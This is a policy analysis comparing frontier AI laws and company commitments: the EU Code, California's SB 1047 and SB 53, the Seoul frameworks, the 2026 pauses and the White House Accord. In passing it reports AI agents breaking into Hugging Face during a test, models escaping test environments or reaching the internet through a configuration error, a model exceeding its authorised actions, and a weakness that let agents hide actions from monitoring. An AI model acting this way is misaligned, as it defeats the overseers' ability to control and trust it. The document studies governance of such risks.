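The earlier threats may have had more influence, but the Commission also had its own reason to go easy on companies. At the Paris summit, a week after Meta and Google had criticised the Code, technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that it would not create "any extra burden". The Commission was by then trying to make European industry more competitive through deregulation. The third draft followed a month later, and the available evidence is not enough to separate the effects of American threats, company lobbying and the Commission's own politics.

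The US government may find it easier to influence enforcement. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. The Commission decides which AI companies to investigate and how heavily to fine them. If it holds back under pressure, outsiders will have no successive drafts to compare.

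## From the SB 1047 veto to SB 53 in California

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both of California's frontier AI bills. The first, SB 1047, passed the Assembly 48–16 and the Senate 30–9 in August 2024, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia entry on the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in September 2025. Because the bills share an author and a purpose, comparing them shows what California gave up and gained between the two.

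### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by *fine-tuning* (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP at a cost of over $10 million.

Developers had to guard against "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage caused by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or by a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

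The duties began before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test the model and when it would shut it down, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer had complied. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request. The shutdown requirement covered only models and copies the developer still controlled, not copies that other people had downloaded.

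Before release, the developer would have to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer would not be allowed to release the model or use it internally, except to continue training and evaluating it. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year. The developer would also have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

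The main legal standard was reasonable care, as in ordinary negligence law. A court would consider how good the company's protocol was, whether the company had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. The attorney general could ask a court to order compliance before any harm occurred, but could seek the main fines only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A first fine could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and later fines could reach 30%.

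### Amendments, supporters and opponents

Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, count ten major revisions before SB 1047 passed. The bill's outline changed little, as the March version already required safeguards from developers, placed duties on computing providers and set up a state oversight body, according to the summary in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

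Legislators made their main concessions in August. They replaced a proposed regulatory agency with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, removed criminal penalties for false statements, and restricted fines in cases where no harm had yet occurred. The bill now required reasonable care instead of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

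OpenAI still opposed the bill, as did many others in Silicon Valley, according to Gluck (2024) in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" that wrote large companies' existing commitments into law, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. That was only partly true, because no earlier commitment had let a court decide whether a company had been careful enough.

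### Newsom's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with much of Wiener's case but objected to the bill's method. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences, and that the state might have to act alone if Congress did not.

Newsom's best-known objection was that a model's size is a poor guide to its risk. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, so a law aimed only at expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". The release of DeepSeek's R1 less than four months after the veto supported his first point, since the model it was built on had used about a thirtieth of the bill's threshold compute. The bill let officials update the compute threshold every year, but this would not have solved the problem, because the statute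 also set a minimum cost of $100 million that could change only with inflation.

However, if small models can also be dangerous, the natural response is to cover more models. The veto left even the largest ones without these rules. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the alternative was to let companies build unsafe systems and then restrict how people used them, with no way to enforce the restrictions. Newsom's objection also applies to SB 53, which has the same 10^26 FLOP threshold.

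*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts Newsom later commissioned, gives a practical reason for using compute. A developer can estimate compute before training, but can test a model's abilities only afterwards and learn its effect on the public only after release. Since SB 1047's duties began before training, it needed a measure available by then. The EU's approach is better because officials can also designate dangerous models below the threshold, which neither California text allows.

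Newsom's second complaint was that the bill ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings and imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions". SB 1047 dealt with mass casualties and comparable disasters, so this criticism fits it less well than it would fit a law about hospital or banking software. A developer would not have had to repeat its tests whenever a customer used the model to draft an email. Judging models only by how customers use them would also miss some risks, since the model that mainly drove the Hugging Face attack in 2026 had no customers.

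He also wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence of where their capabilities were heading. This was his most reasonable objection, since in September 2024 there was little direct evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. But it justified a delay only if the state was prepared to act on the evidence when it came.

### "Trust but verify"

Newsom sought advice from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, but reviewers of the group's draft included Bengio as well as Narayanan and Salib, who disagree about AI safety laws. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025 and took no position on any bill.

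Its guiding principle was "trust but verify", meaning that governments should draw on what developers know about their models, and independent people should check developers' claims. Bommasani and colleagues based this partly on the history of tobacco and oil, where companies knew more about the harms of their products than they told the public. They did not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but they cited a 2024 index on which major developers' average scores for openness were only 34% on training data, 31% on how they reduced risks and 15% on their models' effects after release.

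The group concluded that outside assessment was essential because developers could not fully understand the risks alone. Many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, so outside researchers who do it risk losing their accounts or being sued. The group favoured a *safe harbour*, a legal protection for people who test models in the public interest. It also recommended protecting whistleblowers and requiring developers to report a short, tightly defined list of harmful incidents. Officials could lengthen the list as they learned more, but starting with too broad a list might make the important reports hard to find.

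The group's advice on evidence partly answered Newsom's veto message. It argued that policymakers should use predictions as well as observed harm, and gave the example that nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would be destructive. It also found that the evidence of severe risk had grown since the veto. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning level for cyberattacks. In May, Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The companies ran these tests themselves, but they had little reason to exaggerate such results to regulators.

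### How SB 53 took shape

Wiener's second bill began in early 2025 as a modest measure on whistleblowers and public computing. He expanded it that summer to include safety frameworks. In July, legislators added a requirement to hire outside auditors, but they removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS. The California Legislature's staff analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), records that amendments of 5 September gave the bill its final form. Two of the bill's three sponsoring groups, Encode (then Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, had also backed SB 1047. In a joint statement with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they had called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

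The companies were less hostile this time. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules as a substitute for its own, and the final law meets a small part of this request by letting officials recognise equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents. The Senate approved the final bill by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes.

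The enacted text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), aims to prevent "catastrophic risk": a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It differs from the vetoed bill in most of its provisions:

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million, plus costly fine-tuned versions | Over 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning; no minimum cost |
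| Companies | Developers, operators of large computing clusters, auditors | Developers only, with the heavier duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Published framework | Safety protocol before training, good enough to meet a duty of reasonable care | Framework using the company's own risk thresholds, which it must follow |
| Release | Prohibited if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No limit except the company's own framework |
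| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | None; large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents |
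| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent danger; court orders | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Changing the compute threshold | State agency, by yearly regulation | Legislature, after yearly advice from officials |

### The case that California learned

A supporter of SB 53 could argue that SB 1047 required things that did not yet exist. Annual audits were to begin in January 2026, but the state had until January 2027 to issue binding rules for auditors, and few firms had ever audited a frontier developer. Early audits might have reassured the public without finding much. The bill's standard of reasonable care raised a similar problem, because judges would have had to compare a company with others in an industry that had few settled safety practices.

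Companies already have most of the information that SB 53 requires. The law also makes some of their voluntary promises binding, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. This also helps whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that an employee who reported a company for ignoring its own safety policy might be unprotected, because the company might have broken no law. Under SB 53, a large developer that ignores its framework breaks the law, so employees covered by the law's whistleblower protections can report it.

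SB 53 covers more than SB 1047 in some ways. It explicitly includes models that escape their developer's control, and it counts the extra training behind reasoning models. It also covers cheaply trained models above 10^26 FLOP, which SB 1047 would have excluded. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally, and normally send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months. From 2027, officials must publish yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports. If these reveal serious problems, legislators will have better grounds for a stricter law than they had in 2024.

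### The case that opponents removed the constraints

The evidence of danger grew between the two bills, yet most of the duties became lighter. Critics can point to the law's opening findings, which repeat several of the expert group's principles almost word for word. The group had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as three key instruments for transparency, but the findings leave third-party evaluations off the list. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* describes the law as reflecting the group's work, which is true of disclosure but much less true of verification.

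Without audits or a general duty of care, SB 53 leaves companies a great deal of freedom. A developer can set lenient risk thresholds and comply by meeting them. It can also weaken its framework later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Newsom had called for severe consequences, but a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in the equivalent of the maximum fine for one violation in about 26 minutes. SB 53 provides only for fines when companies fail to meet these safety duties, while SB 1047 would also have allowed court orders.

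The legislature had been willing to go further. The Senate passed SB 1047, the stricter bill, by almost the same margin as SB 53, so the need to win votes there does not explain why SB 53 was lighter. The main obstacle was the governor, who pointed out in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. SB 53 also resembles what one of those companies wanted. According to CSIS, Anthropic published a model transparency law while state bills were under discussion, and that proposal was one of the two lightest of the nine frameworks CSIS compared.

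A former congressional staffer had told Wei and colleagues that large companies may welcome such laws. But SB 53's heavier duties apply only to companies with large revenues, so the law does little to keep out smaller rivals. If industry captured the law, it did so by getting the requirements weakened.

The public evidence does not establish why legislators dropped the audits. They may have thought audits were premature or feared another veto. Outside checks were probably workable, because OpenAI and Google had just signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires external evaluation of many models. Auditing a company's procedures is a different task, but both firms had accepted outside scrutiny in principle. But experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time, so some narrowing was likely even without lobbying. Dropping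 the audits is harder to defend than dropping the shutdown requirement or the rules for computing providers.

### The two texts and the July 2026 attack

The Hugging Face attack is a rough test of how much protection the compromise gave up, assuming the OpenAI prototype was large and expensive enough for SB 1047 to cover it. The bill's toughest rule, the ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk, would probably not have applied, because it exempted reasonable evaluation and the agents were taking part in a test. The ability to shut the model down would have helped only after OpenAI noticed the problem, and by then the attack was over.

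Audits might have helped more. An auditor would have examined OpenAI's internal controls, and Kapoor and Narayanan think known control methods would have prevented the attack. But the first annual audits would have been due during 2026, before the state's rules for auditors were ready. An auditor might have missed the weakness or might not have started work yet.

The two texts differ more clearly on reporting. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report a critical failure of its technical controls if the failure demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The July attack fits that description fairly well. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls, but only if this happens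 outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the attack might qualify, but a company's lawyers could argue that it did not.

The expert group had advised starting with a narrow definition, which is reasonable when officials have few staff. But SB 53 leaves out many near misses, which are among the most useful things a company can report because the state can learn from them without anyone dying. SB 53 does better on internal use, since it requires large developers' frameworks to address models that circumvent oversight. The compromise removed one duty that might have prevented the attack and weakened another that would have informed the state, so the optimists' prediction holds only partly. OpenAI, which California has since sued, has called for a stronger law.

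### What other states kept

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. CSIS found that early versions required outside evaluation, protected whistleblowers and prohibited the release of high-risk models, but none of these provisions remained in the final law. New York adopted California's compute and revenue tests but kept its own 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is faster than California's. CSIS suggests a "lock-in effect" in which legislators elsewhere moved towards California's less controversial text once it was settled. The spread of SB 53 suggests that states learn from one another, but they copied the version that large developers found easiest to accept.

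Illinois's SB 315 is better evidence for the optimists. It has much the same structure as SB 53 but requires outside audits. Auditors must write a report identifying where the developer has failed to comply, and they can face penalties themselves. The bill shows that a state can copy a less demanding law and add back a missing safeguard, even though the industry had resisted the same duty in New York. Nobody yet knows how well the audits will work, and CSIS worries that the penalties could drive away the small, independent evaluators on whom the system depends.

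Two other California bills from 2025 addressed the shortage of trustworthy auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices, giving certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 carried an obvious risk of capture, because developers could have chosen the most lenient certifier and still gained legal protection. CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut have nevertheless enacted a similar model, with "independent verification organisations", and that a draft federal bill combines such a model with a temporary override of state laws on AI development.

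### Where the frameworks agree

CSIS compared six state bills, including both of Wiener's, with the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal. Under all nine, a developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least part of it, assesses its models' risks, and takes steps to reduce them. Nearly all require protection against theft or unauthorised access, and most protect whistleblowers. They differ on outside evaluation, and none of the newer state bills includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

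This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people and companies took part in several of the debates. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was a vice-chair of another of the Code's working groups. CSIS describes the common measures as a minimum that the parties could accept.

The frameworks differ most in which models and harms they cover. The American bills cover weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI, and most also cover loss of control. They set high thresholds for deaths or damage. The EU adds large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, and it covers many more models. In May 2026 Epoch AI had estimates for only three models above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, made by xAI and OpenAI, and for about fifteen more between that and the EU's threshold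 of 10^25. The true numbers are probably higher, since many developers no longer disclose how much compute they use. This also makes enforcement harder, because outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is above the threshold unless its developer tells them.

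## Whether companies kept their voluntary commitments

California and the EU both rely on developers to disclose facts about their models that outsiders cannot easily find. Before either had rules in force, governments had to rely on companies' promises. The Biden administration collected the first major set in July 2023. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

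### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. All 16 made the same eight commitments, which differ a great deal in how easily anyone outside the company can check them:

| Promise | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts attack new models to find weaknesses (*red-teaming*), including any ability to help with weapons, hack or self-replicate | Whether the company reported such tests, but rarely how thorough they were |
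| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | Whether the company had joined a forum for this, but not what it shared there |
| Protect unreleased *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft | Very little, because companies keep most security measures secret |
| Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | The published terms of the reward scheme |
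| Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them | Whether the company's public tools do this |
| Publish reports on major new models' abilities, limits and safety tests | The reports themselves |
| Prioritise research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | Published research, though the text sets no minimum |
| Develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change | Announced projects, though again the text sets no minimum |

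The wording let companies comply without doing much. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded flaws in its models. The schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said that even a scheme with such gaps arguably met the commitment. A clearer lapse was that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the commitments named. Meta replied that it tested its models' ability to hack autonomously.

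The red-teaming promise also covered only major public releases of models more powerful than any then available. It would not have applied to the internal prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Scoring companies on what they disclosed

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to find out whether companies kept their commitments. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The researchers counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

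OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The average was 53.3% in the published paper's results section, 54% in its abstract and 52% in an earlier version.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (The results section also gives 22.9% for this commitment, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none met all three indicators.) They did much better where disclosure also served their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming for every kind of risk on the White House's list.

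A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had done something. This is a harsh rule, because only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything. A company could guard its model weights well, say nothing about it and score zero. It might have good reason to stay silent, since a detailed account of its defences would help a thief.

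The rule is still useful for measuring how much the public can know. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators on weight security, so companies can evidently disclose something about it without revealing everything. The study therefore supports the claim that, at the end of 2024, outsiders could confirm only about half of what companies had promised, but it cannot show that companies broke the other half.

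The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, so Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that made no audio or images got full marks for labelling such content. But some companies that mostly did not develop models scored zero for failing to describe how they protected model weights. This difference in treatment explains part of the gap between the 92.2% average for labelling and the 17% average for weight security.

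The study also has no baseline. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74.4%, but they might have done much of this work without promising anything. Most are also very large companies with plenty of staff to write reports.

Asking the companies directly did not settle much either. In late 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, asked signatories what they had done about each commitment. Amazon described its testing and labelling work in general terms and did not address the commitments one by one (Schrantz, 2025). Google did, but under information sharing it mentioned that it had signed the Seoul commitments, which were another set of promises.

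### The Seoul promise of safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were easier to check, because each of the first 16 signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The signatories included Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

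The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is also more demanding than the White House list. A company must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and explain how it chose them. If it cannot keep the risks below those thresholds, it must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", which could apply even to an internal prototype. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments only "as appropriate".

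Shortly after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the 16, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. More frameworks followed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 by December 2025, when four more companies had joined the original signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* accounts for the other eight signatories. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023 and so has an interest in their success, but anyone can check its count against the published documents.

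| What the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework with conditions for halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Framework with conditions for halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI |
| Framework with conditions for halting development only | Magic, Nvidia |
| Framework with neither | Cohere |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
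| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Twelve of 20 companies kept their promise to publish a framework, which was visible and fairly cheap to do, though some published late. Only six committed in writing to stop both development and deployment, which could cost them money. Even that count is generous, because it includes any halting condition, however loosely worded. xAI's framework, for example, sets out thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

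By mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline, some signatories had still published no framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers, urged Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish a full framework.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy came to include a commitment to halt development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped this commitment in version 3.0, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

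The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. These three and Anthropic are in the top row of the table above. The institute did not grade the other two companies in that row, Microsoft and G42. Its seven graders gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of any company, a C+, while asking it to restore its pledge. The graders are likely to be strict, since they include the founder of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53.

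A reasonable argument for Anthropic's change is that if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, and the public may be no safer. However, the Seoul text makes no exception for what competitors do, and one advantage of 16 companies signing together was that none would have to stop alone. If every company exempts itself as long as its rivals continue, none will stop. The text does let companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, so Anthropic may have complied with the wording of what it signed.

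Anthropic's rewrite of its pledge is a problem for the optimists, who predicted that companies would keep their promises when a breach would be visible and damaging. Anthropic made the change in public and has built much of its reputation on safety, but it evidently judged that falling behind would hurt it more than changing the pledge.

### The pauses of 2026

Six months later, two companies did pause some of their work. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the pause was two weeks long. That month, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of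 its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that month. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

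These decisions are the best evidence that voluntary commitments can work. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by METR, requires safeguards even during development for any model with "Critical" capabilities, meaning ones that could cause severe harm in an unprecedented way. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level in hacking. It paused any internal work on the model that was not done under stronger security controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). This is roughly what the framework prescribes. Having a written rule probably made the decision easier to reach and to defend inside the company.

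The timing suggests that incidents mattered more. OpenAI already had the same kind of framework in July, when its models broke into Hugging Face. It made the August announcement less than three weeks after noticing the attack, and the September pause also followed an escape. A framework that worked as intended would have led to a pause before the first escape.

GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that companies kept their commitments, because OpenAI withheld the model over the results of its own tests. But the company was under heavy public scrutiny by then, and releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been commercially reckless even without a commitment. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have withheld such a model a year earlier.

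The pauses were also much smaller than companies had promised in Seoul. Eleven days is a short delay, and the Seoul text requires a company to stop for as long as it cannot control the risk. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of a longer slowdown or pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, such a pause would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. Neither company had said what would trigger the pause or who would decide when to end it. Companies therefore proved willing to stop briefly on their own to fix a known fault, but none has shown it would accept a long delay while its rivals continued.

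### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed industry coordination on the speed of progress, international cooperation, and *embedded evaluators*, meaning outside experts who work inside a company to check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

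This promise addresses the main weakness of the White House commitments, because an outsider would see what the company does not publish. A pilot review of OpenAI earlier in 2026 suggests that such access could be useful. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. Under a voluntary arrangement, reviewers depend on the company for the access they need to confirm repairs.

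### From promises to law

Supporters of the Seoul commitments expected legislation to follow. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said they would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Both were right about safety frameworks, which the EU's Code of Practice required of its signatories in July 2025 and California's SB 53 required of large developers that September. SB 53 became law about two years after Anthropic published its first safety framework.

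That is fast for a legislature, partly because companies had already tried out much of what the law would require. METR sets passages from company frameworks beside the two legal texts, and the passages have a lot in common with the law. The legal deadlines also seem to have improved the frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies had published fuller ones as the deadlines drew near, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision. The law can also reach companies that ignored the promise. Mistral, for example, signed the Code, so it must write a framework for any model that carries systemic risk.

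But both texts let companies decide how strict their frameworks should be. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause less than two months after the law took effect. On outside testing, the law requires less than companies had already promised. The White House signatories committed to red-teaming by outsiders, while SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators.

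Legislators have most readily made a legal duty of the promise to have a written framework, which leading developers were already keeping. The optimists had predicted that legislators would do this for the promises companies neglected.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, in part to prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team would check that the monitoring worked, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator would also assess it. A committee of independent board members would oversee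 both sets of reports.

The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. In those respects it is no stronger than the 2023 commitments, but it goes further on audits, which California's legislators had removed from SB 53 a year earlier.

The companies have since set deadlines, which the 2023 list lacked. After they met officials on 3 December, the White House announced that they would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the same day. Outsiders will be able to see whether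 a company has hired an auditor on time, but judging the quality of the audit will be harder because the accord does not specify what auditors must test or who may do the work. A company could meet the deadline by hiring a lenient auditor.

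## What government safety institutes could test and change

A government with its own testers does not have to rely on an auditor chosen by the company. Britain began hiring such people in April 2023, when it created a taskforce on advanced AI models. Ministers gave the taskforce £100 million, according to Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes parliamentary records. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, at the end of the first AI Safety Summit. An executive order by President Biden led to an American counterpart inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. The American institute started work in February 2024, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024).

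The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. Companies were already testing their own models, but nobody outside could verify the results. Some tests also require secret knowledge that only governments hold, for example about weapons. According to the paper, the institute was "not a regulator", would not declare any system safe, and would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model.

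Britain's AI Security Institute is now a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. Its American counterpart has less capacity overall, according to an observer cited in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The American body has no permanent legal standing, although members of Congress have drafted bills to give it one.

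Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025. In February, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced in Munich that the British institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI). It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, according to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*. The 2023 plan had given equal prominence to harms such as bias and loss of privacy. The institute was still interested in loss of control, however. Kyle wrote in a letter to Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

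In June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation imposed in the name of national security, but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* found that the institute's main work stayed largely the same. Lutnick also made CAISI the industry's main federal contact on testing, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

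### A pre-release test in 2024

In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Both models are long out of date, but the institutes described their procedure in unusual detail.

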